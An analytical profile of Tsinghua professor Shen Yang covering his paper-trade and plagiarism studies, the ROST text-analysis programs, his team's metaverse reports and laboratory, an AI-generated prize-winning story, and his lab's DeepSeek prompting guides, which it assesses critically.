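# Shen Yang: from online public-opinion research to commentary on generative AI

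## The Wuhan University years: a study of paid-for papers and a text-analysis program

Shen Yang (沈阳) is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, with a joint appointment in the School of Journalism and Communication and the College of AI. He directs the journalism school's New Media Research Center and its Metaverse Culture Laboratory. He has studied the Chinese internet since the 2000s, beginning with plagiarism and online public opinion and later turning to the metaverse and generative AI. At Wuhan University, his team made ROST, a family of free programs for analyzing Chinese text, which researchers in China, Malaysia and Spain have used.

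A few terms recur throughout his work. Online public-opinion research (网络舆情, *wangluo yuqing*) is the Chinese field that collects and analyzes what people say online, often for government bodies and companies. It was already a business by November 2012, when Guangming Daily, reporting on a conference it had co-hosted, described a new monitoring industry short of trained staff. Text mining uses software to find patterns in more text than a person could read. The metaverse is a proposed successor to today's internet, made of shared, immersive virtual spaces. Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer what it receives. A prompt is the instruction a person gives to a generative AI system.

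### His posts, and the question of which Shen Yang

The record of his Wuhan career is patchy. In July 2009, China Daily's *Beijing* (2009) described him as an associate professor in the university's Information Management School. Knowledgespeak's *Illegal Trading Volume of Academic Papers Reaches 1b Yuan*, a digest of a China Radio International report from early 2010, gave him the same rank.

Wuhan University's 2012 list of master's theses in information management, *2012年信息管理学院硕士毕业论文题名录*, names him as supervisor of one thesis, which modelled how public opinion develops, using the stock-market listing of the Zhiyin Media Group as its case. The 2013 list, *2013年信息管理学院硕士学位论文题名录*, names him as supervisor of four. One assessed the quality of weeklies that cover public opinion on current affairs, another described the building of a library of public-opinion cases in politics and law, a third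 examined how opinion leaders who work in the media interact, and the last concerned digital reading rooms as a public service. All five students took their degrees in publishing, so his public-opinion work was growing within a publishing department.

According to his Tsinghua University profile, Shen became a professor and doctoral adviser at 34. The profile doesn't give the year or the university. If the 2009 and 2010 reports gave his rank correctly, he was promoted in 2010 or later. Neither thesis list shows a doctoral graduate under him, but a doctoral student who started with him in 2010 or 2011 might well not have finished by 2013. The profile lists no degrees, and it remains unclear where or what he studied.

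The profile also doesn't mention Wuhan, so other evidence is needed to show that the Wuhan associate professor and the Tsinghua professor are the same person. The best evidence is in *AI模拟社会研究资料*, a collection of research materials on simulating societies with AI that his own research team, 清新研究团队, published in March 2026. It says he has been, in succession, a professor of computing, information management, journalism and communication, and AI. Information management is the name of the Wuhan school. The report gives the same contact address as his Tsinghua profile, which indicates that it describes the Tsinghua professor, and the team's list of its past reports goes back to a 2007 work on virtual communities.

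The identification has two weak points. The description does not name Wuhan, and the team notes on the first page that AI gathered the material and wrote and checked the report, with no human involvement beyond starting it. However, the Tsinghua profile lists online public opinion as a research field, and several of the Wuhan theses are on that topic. The matching details make the identification very likely, but it is still an inference.

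Shen Yang's name (沈阳) is hard to search for because the same two characters spell the city of Shenyang and several other academics share the name. They include a chip engineer at East China Normal University, a biochemist at HKUST (Guangzhou) who studies memory, and a materials scientist at Qilu University of Technology who works on glass and carbon. The chip engineer is the easiest to confuse with him because the engineer earned his doctorate at Tsinghua.

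### Plagiarism software and the trade in papers

In 2009 the press was interested in Shen for his work on plagiarism. He had released the ROST anti-plagiarism program in April 2008. According to Shine's *Call to get tough on copied papers*, the program compared a paper with a database of 18.8 billion web pages and 4.9 million papers and underlined similar passages. More than 20 universities and 100 magazines were using it. Shen thought an expert should check any paper with a match, because two texts can be similar by accident.

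Shen spoke frankly to reporters about the problems with his tool. He wanted universities to use it widely, but earlier papers contained so much plagiarism that wide use would cause "academic disorder". He wanted it to be free, but someone had to pay for the servers. Authors needed to be able to check their own work, but the same check would show a cheat which sentences to reword. He told Shine that software alone could not stop the practice, and asked for a law against plagiarism and for peer review in which authors and reviewers are both anonymous.

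*Empirical analysis on chinese academic plagiarism* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2009), a two-page conference paper from that June, is probably also his. The subject and year fit, but the bibliographic entry gives no affiliation for the first author, "Yang Shen".

The study that made him widely quoted followed in January 2010, after his team had spent three years researching paper trading and illegal periodicals. The team estimated that the trade in academic papers was worth about 1 billion yuan (US$146 million) in 2009. In February 2010, Ding reported for the science news site SciDev.Net that this was five times the 2007 figure, while Knowledgespeak reported nearly 5.5 times. Those ratios would put the 2007 market between 180 and 200 million yuan.

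Shen called the business "a massive and integrated production chain", and he counted five dubious practices in it:

- journals that charge authors hundreds or thousands of yuan and skip peer review;
- the founding of illegitimate journals;
- ghostwriting;
- brokering, in which an agency takes a fee to place a paper in a particular journal;
- the invention of awards by illegitimate journals.

Shen attributed the trade in papers to a shortage of journal space. Universities and research institutes tied promotion and graduation to publication, and many would not award a doctorate to a candidate who had not published a paper. Knowledgespeak reported that 11.8 million people had to publish, most of them at least once a year, while legitimate journals had room for 2.48 million papers a year, or one for nearly every five people. Illegitimate journals met the excess demand. According to Ding, they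 were usually thicker than recognized journals and set in smaller type to fit in as many papers as possible. Shen proposed lifting the publishing requirement for teachers, researchers and students, and moving journals online to save on printing.

The figures are less reliable than their long use in the press suggests. Ding gives almost the same supply, about 2.5 million papers a year from nearly 9,500 publications, but puts demand at 30 million people, or twelve for every paper published. That count includes teachers, lecturers, students, technicians and researchers who were seeking publication, so it may cover a wider group than the 11.8 million who were obliged to publish. Neither report explains the difference.

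A bigger gap is how the study arrived at 1 billion yuan. Ding and Knowledgespeak give the sum without a sample, a price list or a formula, and so does CBS News' *Rampant Academic Cheating Hurts China's Ambition*, which covered the study later in 2010. If the average customer paid 1,000 yuan, the total implies a million paid-for papers a year, equal to two-fifths of all the places in legal journals. At 300 yuan, the usual fee of a ghostwriter CBS News interviewed, it implies more than 3 million, which is more than the legal journals could print. The implied number of papers depends heavily on the assumed price, but the total is plausible if most customers paid well above the ghostwriter's rate, as people who bought a place in a journal probably did.

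The fivefold growth seems even less reliable. A team will find more of an underground market in its third year of looking than in its first, and without knowing the team's method, readers can't tell how much of the increase came from growth in the trade and how much from better detection.

CBS News also reported the finding that more than 70 percent of the papers bought and sold in 2007 contained plagiarism. The anti-plagiarism program could have produced a figure like this, though CBS News does not link the two.

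Journalists kept using the estimate for at least eleven years. In September 2018 Caixin Global's *Chinese Thesis Ghostwriting Scandal Reveals Huge Gray Market* cited the 1 billion yuan and called Shen an associate professor of publishing science at Wuhan. That title matches the thesis lists, but Caixin probably took it from the same older source as the number, so it is poor evidence of where he worked in 2018. In January 2021 a Guangming Daily reporter opened an article on the same trade, Huanqiu's *破“五唯”能否刹住学术交易之风*, with the team's finding and asked what had changed in ten years. The reporter found current prices, such as 39,000 yuan for a paper in the lowest tier of internationally indexed journals, but no newer total. WENR, an education journal, credited the growth estimate to Wuhan University as a whole. Caixin Global and Guangming Daily both correctly dated the sum to 2009, but the later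 coverage did not make clear that one team had estimated it by an unstated method.

### How ROST turns a text into numbers

Two other programs in the ROST family have long been used in research papers. ROST CM does content mining, which involves counting words and mapping the networks they form, and ROST EA does sentiment analysis, which sorts texts by whether they express approval or disapproval. *Public perception of cultural ecosystem services in historic districts* (Pan, Nik Hashim and Goh, 2024) attributes ROST EA to Shen Yang's team at Wuhan. *Analysis of the Evolution of User Emotion* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021) credits version 6 of ROST CM to the university's "ROST virtual learning team". A researcher without programming skills can load a file of comments or news items and get tables, which must account for much of the programs' appeal.

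An invented review of an old shopping street, made up purely as an illustration, shows the steps:

> 老街很漂亮，小吃很好吃，但是人太多。
>
> (The old street is very beautiful, the snacks are very tasty, but there are too many people.)

**Word segmentation.** Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the software must first identify where each word ends. Here the result would be 老街 / 很 / 漂亮 / 小吃 / 很 / 好吃 / 但是 / 人 / 太 / 多, or "old street, very, beautiful, snacks, very, tasty, but, people, too, many". Mistakes at this stage affect every later step. If the program split 好吃 ("tasty") into 好 ("good") and 吃 ("eat"), the count for "tasty" would be too low and "eat" would appear as a topic. Users can reduce such errors by editing the program's word list. In a study of 1,890 posts about COVID-19 on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, Xu and colleagues added the names of regions, countries and medicines, and merged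 different words for the disease so they would count as one.

**Frequency counts.** The program then counts each word. The most common word in the invented review is 很 ("very"), which appears twice. It is no use to a researcher, so users filter out function words. Removing "very", "but" and "too" leaves six words, each with a count of one. Over thousands of reviews, the counts show what people talk about most. In the Zhihu titles, after this kind of cleaning, Xu and colleagues found "COVID-19" 751 times, "epidemic" 554 times, "United States" 317 times and "China" 301 times.

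**Co-occurrence networks.** The next step is to count which words appear together. If the unit is the whole review, its six remaining words form fifteen pairs, each counted once. A network built from a single review is useless because every word connects to every other. With many reviews, some pairs occur more often than others. For example, "snacks" and "tasty" might appear together in 900 reviews, but "snacks" and "people" in only 40. In a diagram with words as points and shared appearances as lines, the frequent pairs form clusters that a researcher can read as topics. In *Analyzing the Characteristics of Policies and Political Institutions*, Dong, Zhou and Zhang (2022) used ROST CM and VOSviewer, a program for drawing such networks, to sort the frequent keywords of 445 Chinese pandemic policies into six groups.

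Researchers still use this technique, which belongs to a family of methods usually called semantic network analysis. *Understanding Social Support and Opinion Leaders in a Tuberculosis-Related Online Community* (Fan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses semantic network analysis to find the topics around ten leading members of a patients' forum.

**Sentiment scores.** According to Pan and colleagues, ROST EA looks up words in a sentiment dictionary and adjusts the result with grammar rules. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the dictionary gives "beautiful" and "tasty" 2 points each, that one rule multiplies a word's points by 1.5 after "very", and that "too many" subtracts 2 points. The review then scores 3 for the street, 3 for the snacks and −2 for the crowd, for a total of 4.

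Sentiment scores from ROST programs can be compared across studies only after checking which program and scale each study used. Yang, Ruan and Zhang (2023) report in *Our City Will Be the First* that ROST CM6 scores neutral texts as 0, positive texts above 0 and negative texts below it, with each side graded from low through moderate to high on a scale of 10. Pan and colleagues report that in ROST EA, 5 is neutral, higher scores are positive and lower scores are negative. A score of 4 is therefore mildly positive in the first paper but negative in the second.

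Dictionary scoring is a simple method that scores words without interpreting what the reviewer means. A sarcastic "very beautiful" gets the same points as a sincere one, and a complaint in words outside the dictionary gets none. In the invented review, 多 ("many") is a neutral word, so the program detects the complaint only if it has a rule for 太 ("too") in front of it. A present-day language model given the same review can interpret the whole sentence, and will usually detect sarcasm too. The dictionary's advantage is that a researcher can trace every point in a score to a word and a rule.

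Pan and colleagues ran 14,681 visitor comments on four historic districts of Fuzhou through ROST EA and found positive emotions in 80.61 percent. Only a score of exactly 5 counts as neutral on their scale, so that share includes visitors who were barely satisfied as well as those who were delighted.

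## At Tsinghua: public-opinion data and the metaverse

No reliable date has been found for Shen's move from Wuhan to Tsinghua, nor any account of what the School of Journalism and Communication hired him to do. He was still supervising master's students at Wuhan in 2013 and was at Tsinghua by September 2021, when his team there released its first metaverse report.

A 2017 paper may narrow the gap. Tsinghua University's profile of Jin Jianbin, a professor in the same school, lists a study of science communication on the messaging app WeChat, with a fourth author called 沈阳. Shen's team studied WeChat for years, so the co-author is probably him, but he could have worked with Jin while still employed in Wuhan.

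Jin ran the New Media Research Center, which Shen now directs, from June 2020 to September 2022 and took over the university library the next month, according to Jin's profile. Shen therefore most likely became director in the autumn of 2022 or later. He may also have served a term before June 2020, but there is no evidence of one. While Jin was director, Shen's team published under the center's name, and the team's January 2022 report lists Shen as a professor, with no post at the center. That April, he became director of the Metaverse Culture Laboratory.

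His appointment in the College of AI is undated too. In February 2024 China Daily described him only as a professor of journalism and communication, so the AI post may have come later, though newspapers often give just one of a professor's titles.

### Measuring what people say online

Most of the evidence for Shen's standing in public-opinion research at Tsinghua comes from his official university profile. According to the profile, he is the principal expert of a major project on internet governance under the National Social Science Fund, a state grant program. He also sits on nearly ten expert committees of ministries and commissions, and he designed a big-data platform that processes more than 100 million entries a day. The profile doesn't give the project's title or year, name any of the ministries, or define what counts as an entry.

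The platform figure works out at about 1,160 entries a second, which is at least believable if an entry is a single post or comment. In Tsinghua University's *元宇宙发展研究报告2.0版* (2022), the second version of the metaverse report, Shen's team reported holding on the order of 100 billion items of data and described an opinion-analysis platform covering eight languages. Collecting 100 billion entries at the profile's rate would take 1,000 days, so the two figures are consistent if they describe the same system, though both come from Shen's side.

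The same report applies the team's methods to discussion of the metaverse. To date when the idea caught on in each province, the researchers counted mentions and compared their 7-day and 14-day running averages. They treated the day the 7-day average rose above the 14-day average as the breakout. Beijing passed this test on 11 October 2021, and the last five regions, including Tibet and Qinghai, passed it between 30 October and 3 November. By this measure, the idea spread across the country in 24 days. But the test detects a rise relative to the recent past, so a province with a handful of posts can pass it as easily as Beijing.

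The team also compared the daily volume of online discussion with the average share price of the ten largest metaverse stocks from 25 November 2021 to 7 January 2022. The correlation was 0.545, with no clear lag, so a straight-line fit would account for about 30 percent of the variation in price. Excited posts may have pushed up the shares, or rising shares may have prompted the posts, but six weeks of data aren't enough to show which.

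The ten most-discussed negative topics of 2021 are perhaps the most informative result. More than half of the attention measured across them went to people selling metaverse training courses to cheat buyers. Doubts about whether the technology existed ranked second, with a much smaller share.

### What the team meant by the metaverse

Shen was writing about the subject by 2007, when he proposed principles for moving information between separate virtual spaces in a paper on virtual communities. His team returned to the field in February 2021 with a report on virtual humans, written mainly by the postdoctoral researcher You Keke. Version 1.0 of the metaverse report followed on 16 September 2021 and version 2.0 on 21 January 2022. The team planned three more, for June and October 2022 and February 2023.

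The team counted more than ten million readers for version 1.0, though it is unclear whether this means people or clicks. The report did circulate well beyond the university, and the Chinese study app Xuexi Qiangguo carried a video version.

The case for a new internet began with complaints that a few companies controlled the mobile internet, that users didn't control the income from the content they produced, and that a phone screen could show only two dimensions. In version 2.0, the Tsinghua University team defined the metaverse as a next-generation internet and form of society with three attributes. It would extend space and time through immersive displays and digital twins (live virtual copies of real things), bring people, virtual humans and robots together through AI, and have its own economy, in which users could make and own things.

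Shen gave China Daily a shorter version in 2024, with three dimensions:

- **A spatial internet.** Users move through places instead of opening pages. A shop becomes a room that a customer can walk around.
- **Immersive experience.** A headset or similar device supplies sight, sound and eventually touch, so that the user feels present in the room.
- **Value exchange on Web 3.0.** Web 3.0 is a proposed web in which users own digital goods, with the ownership recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. The customer could buy a virtual jacket in the shop, wear it elsewhere and sell it to someone else.

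Both versions include the economy. The later version raises immersion to a dimension of its own and omits the robots and virtual humans that were prominent in 2022.

The team expected the economic part to work differently in China too. American platforms would use cryptocurrencies and public blockchains, so buyers would also risk losing money if the currency fell. Chinese platforms would use the digital yuan (the central bank's electronic currency) and blockchains run by approved groups of organizations. Buyers there could still lose money if the price of an item fell, but not because the currency collapsed.

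Some of the 2022 material is closer to science fiction. The team imagined one person with several virtual copies and several lifelike robot doubles, all sharing their memories with the original. Someone working in another city could leave a double at home to keep their parents company, then call up its memories to see how they were. One difficulty the team noticed was that a partner in a long-distance relationship might come to prefer the double. It proposed letting copies act anonymously in public as long as the authorities could trace each one to a real person, who would answer for its conduct.

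### Forecasts and warnings

The most testable claims in version 2.0 concern sales of hardware. Virtual reality (VR) headsets replace the user's view with a virtual scene, while augmented reality (AR) glasses add digital images to the real one. The team's figures for annual shipments, in millions, were as follows:

| Year | VR headsets | AR glasses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (actual) | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| 2021 (estimate) | 11.0 | 0.7 |
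| 2022 (forecast) | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| 2025 (forecast) | 31.1 | 23.0 |
| 2030 (forecast) | 94.9 | 499.3 |

The team called the 2025 VR figure optimistic. Most of the curve is compound growth. The VR figures rise by 20 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, and by 25 percent a year after that. The AR figures rise by 85 percent a year from 2026, taking the number of glasses from 23 million to nearly 500 million in five years. The team gave no reason for these rates. The AR forecast also depends on a sevenfold jump in 2022, although the team wrote elsewhere in the report that no mature consumer AR product existed. However, it expected a headset from Apple to boost the market sharply, and cited an analyst's forecast of 15 to 20 million Apple devices in 2025.

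The researchers had good reason to be more careful. They noted that the industry's 2016 forecasts for VR and AR were far too high by 2020, and blamed immature technology, high costs, weak chips and a bubble, conditions that still existed in January 2022.

They were more cautious about the longer term. They thought a metaverse that engaged all the senses was about ten years away, and that VR would need at least that long to overcome the dizziness that limited most sessions to 35 minutes.

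The team's warnings have more substance than the sales curve. They cover addiction, loss of the sense of self, theft of personal data, pyramid schemes and new monopolies. The team's argument about virtual land is good. Land in a real city is scarce, but a platform can make more virtual plots whenever it has the computing power, so prices stay high only while users agree to treat the plots as scarce. The platform may also close, and the land would then disappear.

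Yet the team said that ordinary people who wanted to take part could, with caution, buy metaverse shares, funds and digital collectibles. It also had a stake in the outcome, since it was guiding two industry teams, one in AI and the metaverse and one in robotics, and had designed metaverse plans for more than 40 industries. That is a reason to discount its forecasts, though it doesn't make its warnings insincere.

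### The laboratory and its sponsor

The Metaverse Culture Laboratory opened on 16 April 2022, as the journalism school marked its twentieth anniversary. According to the school's announcement, which Lanzhou University reprinted in a planning bulletin, the digital publisher COL (中文在线) supported the laboratory's construction, and the school would organize research with departments across Tsinghua. Shen became the laboratory's director. Hu Yu, the school's Party secretary, chaired its management committee, with COL's chairman, Tong Zhilei, as co-chair.

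The announcement didn't give the value of COL's support or specify whether it came as money, equipment or staff. COL held more than 5 million digital works, had 4.3 million registered authors, and had set up metaverse companies in Hangzhou and Hainan. Shen's team brought three research groups, on spatial, symbiotic and contract intelligence, which closely match the three attributes in its definition.

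The arrangement let a company with metaverse businesses help run a laboratory that studied the metaverse industry. The laboratory planned an index of the metaverse and another of virtual humans, which could end up rating COL or its competitors. The January report, released while the laboratory was still in preparation, had included a flattering page about COL's catalog and prospects. It is unknown whether the two sides were in talks by then, and the page mentions no connection.

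Trivium China's *Dexter's metaverse lab* (2022) reported in February on a metaverse laboratory founded under an industry association called the Metaverse Consensus Circle. Shen's laboratory came later, so Tsinghua University (2022) was wrong to repeat, in an English news item, The Crypto Times's claim that it was the first in China. Shen himself claimed only that it was one of the earliest at a Chinese university and the first devoted to culture.

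### The critics, and what happened next

In version 2.0, the team collected criticism of the metaverse. He Baohong of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology thought people had reason to want new experiences, but that some ambitions for the metaverse went beyond the available technology. James Liang (梁建章), co-founder of the travel company Ctrip, worried that easy virtual pleasures would weaken people's desire to explore the real world, leading to falling births and stagnant technology.

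The team also used the list to correct a rumor that the science-fiction writer Liu Cixin had attacked the metaverse. It quoted him as telling a reporter that he had never commented on the metaverse and didn't know much about it. In the China Youth Daily interview that Huanqiu republished, he then said he saw nothing new in it, but the team's quotation stops just before that remark.

The team replied to the charge of hype by saying that the metaverse was partly a bubble and partly real. Some companies had merely adopted the label, but the underlying technologies existed, and the field needed both support and regulation. The team then argued for moving fast, on the rule of thumb that the first company into a market takes more than half of it. This is the weak point of the reply, because it assumes that the market will appear. To people who shared Liang's worry, the team answered that virtual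 life would still depend on the real world for energy and ideas, and that people could explore space through robot doubles. That shows virtual life and space exploration can coexist, but Liang's concern was whether people would still want to go to space.

Version 2.0, published on 21 January 2022, predicted a shakeout among companies that were metaverse firms in name only, but a favorable long-term trend for metaverse stocks. Deloitte's *元宇宙综观* (2022) placed the market's turning point in February, when shares in Meta, the renamed Facebook, fell sharply and metaverse companies were already worth clearly less than at their peak three months earlier.

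In a 2023 white paper, the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission found that some of the basic technology was still immature, parts of the supply chain were missing and there were too few business models. Shen's team had named the same weaknesses a year earlier, so its account of the obstacles held up well. Checking the sales forecast for 2025 requires shipment figures for that year.

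In February 2024 Shen told China Daily that the metaverse needed further technical refinement. He still thought it had immense potential to create jobs, and gave no date for its arrival.

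## Generative AI in practice: a prize-winning story and the DeepSeek guides

Shen moved gradually from the metaverse to generative AI. In 2023 he used a language model to generate a science-fiction story whose heroine explores the metaverse. The Metaverse Culture Laboratory kept its name when it began publishing guides to AI. Tsinghua University's profile of him now lists AI-generated content first among his research areas and the metaverse last.

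The profile describes the new work mostly by volume, citing more than 10,000 AI-generated paintings and more than 1,000 pieces of music. It also credits Shen and the state broadcaster CCTV with co-creating *Chinese Mythology*, which it calls China's first AI micro-short film, but it gives no release date and doesn't explain who did what. The university wrongly called the laboratory the first of its kind, so this claim needs checking too.

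The profile does not name any research report on AI-generated content. A guide by Tao Wei, a doctoral student on Shen's team, gives a better idea of the research.

### Studying what models write

Tao, in *普通人如何抓住DeepSeek红利* ("How ordinary people can benefit from DeepSeek"), summarizes an experiment on whether a model runs out of new things to write in a long conversation. The researchers varied how strongly the questions pushed toward a single answer, and ran conversations of 50, 100 and 150 exchanges. They scored the output with a weighted sum:

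score = 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × repetition

They measured similarity by comparing the texts' word counts. Two texts that use the same words in the same proportions have a similarity of 1. Repetition is the share of two-word sequences that recur. A higher combined score means staler text. For example, a similarity of 0.9 and a repetition of 0.5 give a score of 0.74.

Questions with one natural answer produced more uniform text than open questions, and long conversations settled into fixed patterns. But the type of question had a clear effect only on repetition, which has the smaller weight. Tao supports the weights with a 1999 study of social networks, which seems a weak basis for scoring prose. The method also detects repeated wording better than repeated ideas, because a model that makes the same point in new words gets a low score.

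In another experiment, 50 simulated people, each run by a language model, discussed climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines for 30 days, producing 194,699 dialogues. When a tenth of the simulated people spread misleading information, discussion became more frequent and opinions more varied. Because this public-opinion research used simulated people, it can't establish that real people would react the same way.

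The team also began to monitor the models. In *DeepSeek如何赋能职场应用* ("How DeepSeek can help at work"), Xiang presents a tool that asks language models hard questions about governments, companies, people, cities and events. It looks for negative answers that could set off a public-opinion crisis, then suggests ways to improve AI search results. A client could use the tool to bury fair criticism as well as to correct errors.

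### "Land of Machine Memories"

The story "Land of Machine Memories" (机忆之地) began when Fu Changyi, who directs the science-fiction committee of the Jiangsu Popular Science Writers Association and knew of Shen's AI research, asked him to enter the association's competition. The competition was mainly for beginners aged 14 to 45, according to China Daily's *Possible indicator of things to come* (2024). Locus' *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition* (2024) noted that the rules did not ban AI.

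In the story, a neural engineer named Li Xiao loses all memory of her family in a failed experiment and searches for it with an AI companion, Neura. The model also generated the title, the illustrations and the pen name, QuartZen.

Because the model could handle only a limited length of text, Shen started with an outline, which it generated within seconds from a few keywords. He then had the model fill out the outline, settled the idea for each paragraph in turn, and put the pieces together. This took 66 rounds of prompts over about three hours of intermittent work. China Daily reports a draft of 43,061 words (the units are actually Chinese characters) and a final story of 5,915, about 14 percent of the draft.

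The 43,061 characters are more likely to be everything the model wrote in 66 rounds, including outlines and rejected passages, than a short novel that Shen cut down, so "draft" is probably the wrong word for them. Shen published the story online with earlier versions and his prompts. Readers discussed them under a linguist's skeptical Language Log post, *AI wins literary prize?* (2023), and one reader, Jonathan Smith, found the earlier versions hardly longer than the final one.

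Smith reported that in many of the prompts, Shen told the model to strictly follow the outline when writing the next paragraph. In others, Shen demanded something shocking and never seen before. When Shen asked for a passage in the style of Franz Kafka, the model wrote that the heroine "stood there like a character in Kafka's works". To fix this, Shen forbade the word "Kafka" and tried again. As far as the readers could tell, Shen did not name the model, so nobody else could repeat the experiment exactly.

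Fu did not tell the judges that AI had written the story, and only one of the six realized it. Three voted for it, which was enough for a second prize; a special prize required five votes. Wang Yanzhong, a novelist on the panel, thought it was outstanding compared with beginners' work. Another novelist, Suo Hefu, found it disjointed and weak as literature but gave it 72 points, while some human entries got 27.

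The contest gave prizes to a large share of its entries. China Daily reports 90 winners among nearly 200 entries, although its breakdown adds up to 65. Thirty-eight entries won a second prize or better, which Language Log put at about one in five. So a professor who wrote the prompts and chose among the results got an AI-written story into the top fifth of a beginners' contest. That was still a notable result for 2023, but a single entry is little evidence of how often it would happen.

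Language Log readers were harsher than the panel. Philip Hand compared the prose to bad translation, a style he knew from Chinese pulp fiction. Nothing in it struck him as inhuman, however. Smith mocked a twist in which the whole adventure turns out to be a simulation and the heroine wakes up in a hospital bed.

A passage near the end, in which Neura tells Li that emotions are an attempt to fill an eternal emptiness, impressed Shen most. He called it a case of "emergence", meaning knowledge or behavior beyond human control. His colleague Chen Huimin defined the term more technically for China Daily, as a sudden change in a model's abilities once it reaches a certain size. The passage is poor evidence of emergence in either sense, because Shen had asked for the ending repeatedly until he got one he liked, and human writers have long described desire as an emptiness that nothing can fill.

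In May 2026 the New Statesman's *art against the machine* reported that an allegedly AI-written story had won a regional prize in a much larger contest, the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, ahead of 7,806 rivals. This time no organizer knew about the alleged AI use.

### The 104-page guide

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, meaning that it worked through intermediate steps before answering. R1 was free to use, and millions of people suddenly had a capable model without instructions for using it.

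In February, Shen's laboratory released *DeepSeek from Beginner to Mastery 2025*, a free 104-page manual. *Tsinghua users' guide on DeepSeek goes viral* (Zou, 2025) names Shen as the team's leader but not the individual writers. *How to Use DeepSeek*, a repost by Data Thinking Notes, credits the laboratory's postdoctoral team with a DeepSeek guide, possibly this one. How much Shen wrote himself is unknown.

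According to Zou, the manual combines theory with case studies, and its advice on prompts includes breaking up tasks, refining results over several rounds and avoiding common mistakes. Tao's guide explains the same techniques with examples.

Tao warns against a prompt like "write some sorting code", which doesn't specify the method or whether the user wants a test. For a general model, Tao suggests asking for an explanation of quicksort (a standard sorting method), then the code and a test on an example. For a reasoning model, Tao recommends simply asking for quicksort in Python, because step-by-step orders can interfere with the model's own reasoning.

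Refinement over several rounds is easier to see in Tao's example of an employee who needs three days off, a week before a product launch, because an elderly relative has had a stroke. Tao splits the problem into three prompts:

1. The employee asks how to raise the subject with a boss who may be annoyed.
2. The employee pastes in a draft, which says only that something has come up at home and that the employee will try to keep up with the project. The model suggests naming the medical emergency, apologizing for the timing and offering to be available for urgent problems.
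3. The employee asks how to respond if the boss wants a shorter absence. The model suggests sympathy, a firm return date and a plan for the work.

The finished request is much better than the draft. It also states that a colleague called Liu has taken over the testing, a detail that is not in any of the prompts. If the model made that up, the employee has to arrange the handover before sending the message.

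Tao lists four traps for users: giving too many or too few instructions, expecting a perfect answer on the first attempt, building their own opinion into the question, and believing a hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact). To counter bias, Tao recommends wording questions neutrally and asking for opposing views.

Shen told Zou that free tutorials would let everyone use and master AI instead of being dominated by it. He compared the tutorials to martial arts training: "You can fight without mastering the Chinese martial arts," but people who learn them fight better. He also said he had interacted with AI models and applications around 30,000 times. If he started when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he averaged roughly 37 interactions a day, which is a lot but not implausible.

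The guide was free, but the team also promoted its products in its guides. Tao's guide has a page on a tool that writes commentaries in a minute, with a link to the website of ZeeLin, an AI company where Shen is chief scientist.

Zou's article appeared in China Daily on 13 February 2025, and Shenzhen Daily's *Tsinghua's DeepSeek guide goes viral* (2025) repeated most of it the next day. Both headlines call the guide viral, but neither article gives download or reader numbers. The like counts they give are for other people's tutorials.

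### Guides for the office and for everyday life

Dr. Xiang Anling wrote the office guide for people who use AI at work. The cover lists Xiang under both Minzu University of China and Shen's team. Xiang starts with the choice between two DeepSeek models. V3, the general model, suits tasks with a clear procedure and a predictable result, while R1 suits open-ended problems that can be approached in many ways. Yangzhou University hosts a copy of the guide.

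For structured requests, Xiang offers a template called RTGO. A user who wants a report on public reaction to an event would fill it in like this:

- **Role:** an experienced data analyst.
- **Task:** write a public-opinion report on the event, using the background supplied.
- **Goal:** help the company's managers decide how to respond.
- **Objective:** the required length, structure, style and format.

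The last two labels are confusing, since "objective" here means the working requirements. For open questions to R1, Xiang drops nearly all of this and advises users to leave out the role, the structure, the examples and any instruction to think step by step. Yet the same guide later recommends a detailed framework of roles, skills, limits and workflow for R1. The two recommendations are consistent if the framework is for building a reusable tool, such as a generator of slide outlines, and the short prompt is for a single question.

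Much of the rest is about passing work between programs. DeepSeek writes an outline, and a presentation tool turns it into slides. For a poster, DeepSeek describes the layout, colors and lettering, and an image generator draws it. Xiang also warns about bias, copyright and leaks of confidential data, and tells companies to have a person review important decisions.

Tao's guide, for everyday users, is livelier and less careful. In one scenario, an employee has an hour to produce a 10,000-character proposal for a logistics park. Tao advises reaching the length first and polishing later. The employee is told to have the model invent plausible figures, mark them "example" to avoid blame, and enlarge the headings and spacing to fill more pages. The label may protect the employee, but the client still gets a plan based on made-up numbers. Tao also suggests asking the model for the text of five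 national policies from 2023, with their document numbers. Without a search of official sources, the model could easily invent policies, a problem Tao describes later in the guide's discussion of hallucination.

Elsewhere, without citing any studies, Tao promises that DeepSeek will cut a working mother's morning stress by 65 percent and make emergency rescues 3.2 times faster.

### Credit for the wrong department

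People often shared the 104-page manual as "Tsinghua's guide", and some guessed wrong about who at Tsinghua had made it. *2025清华DeepSeek指南* (公子世无双, 2025), an article posted on Baidu's cloud site on 25 September 2025, credited the university's computer science department and unnamed top laboratories. It also called DeepSeek a programming framework developed mainly by Tsinghua's AI research institute, and compared its speed with real frameworks such as PyTorch.

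Almost none of this is true. The manual came from a laboratory in the journalism school, and DeepSeek is a separate company that makes language models. The article fits Tao's warning signs for hallucinations well: precise figures that nobody can verify, and professional-sounding terms for things that don't exist. The page showed only 201 views, so it probably misled few people. Still, the mistake gives the manual the wrong kind of authority, because it was made by communication researchers explaining how to use a model they had no part in building.

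### What still works in 2026

The advice for R1 has lasted better than the advice for V3, because leading models now commonly reason before they answer. In October, Sichuan University Library (2025) told DeepSeek users that they no longer needed to add "let's think step by step", because the model already did this. That phrase is the eighth of ten levels in Xiang's ranking of prompt techniques.

Shen built his story paragraph by paragraph because the model couldn't handle a long text. A 2026 model can write 6,000 characters in a single answer, but breaking up a task still helps because the user can check the outline before the model builds a whole report on it.

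The advice to verify answers has held up best. The library warned that DeepSeek could still give false citations, and recommended asking follow-up questions and comparing several answers. Tao suggests asking the model for its sources, but a model can invent a source as easily as a fact, so this helps only if the user opens them.

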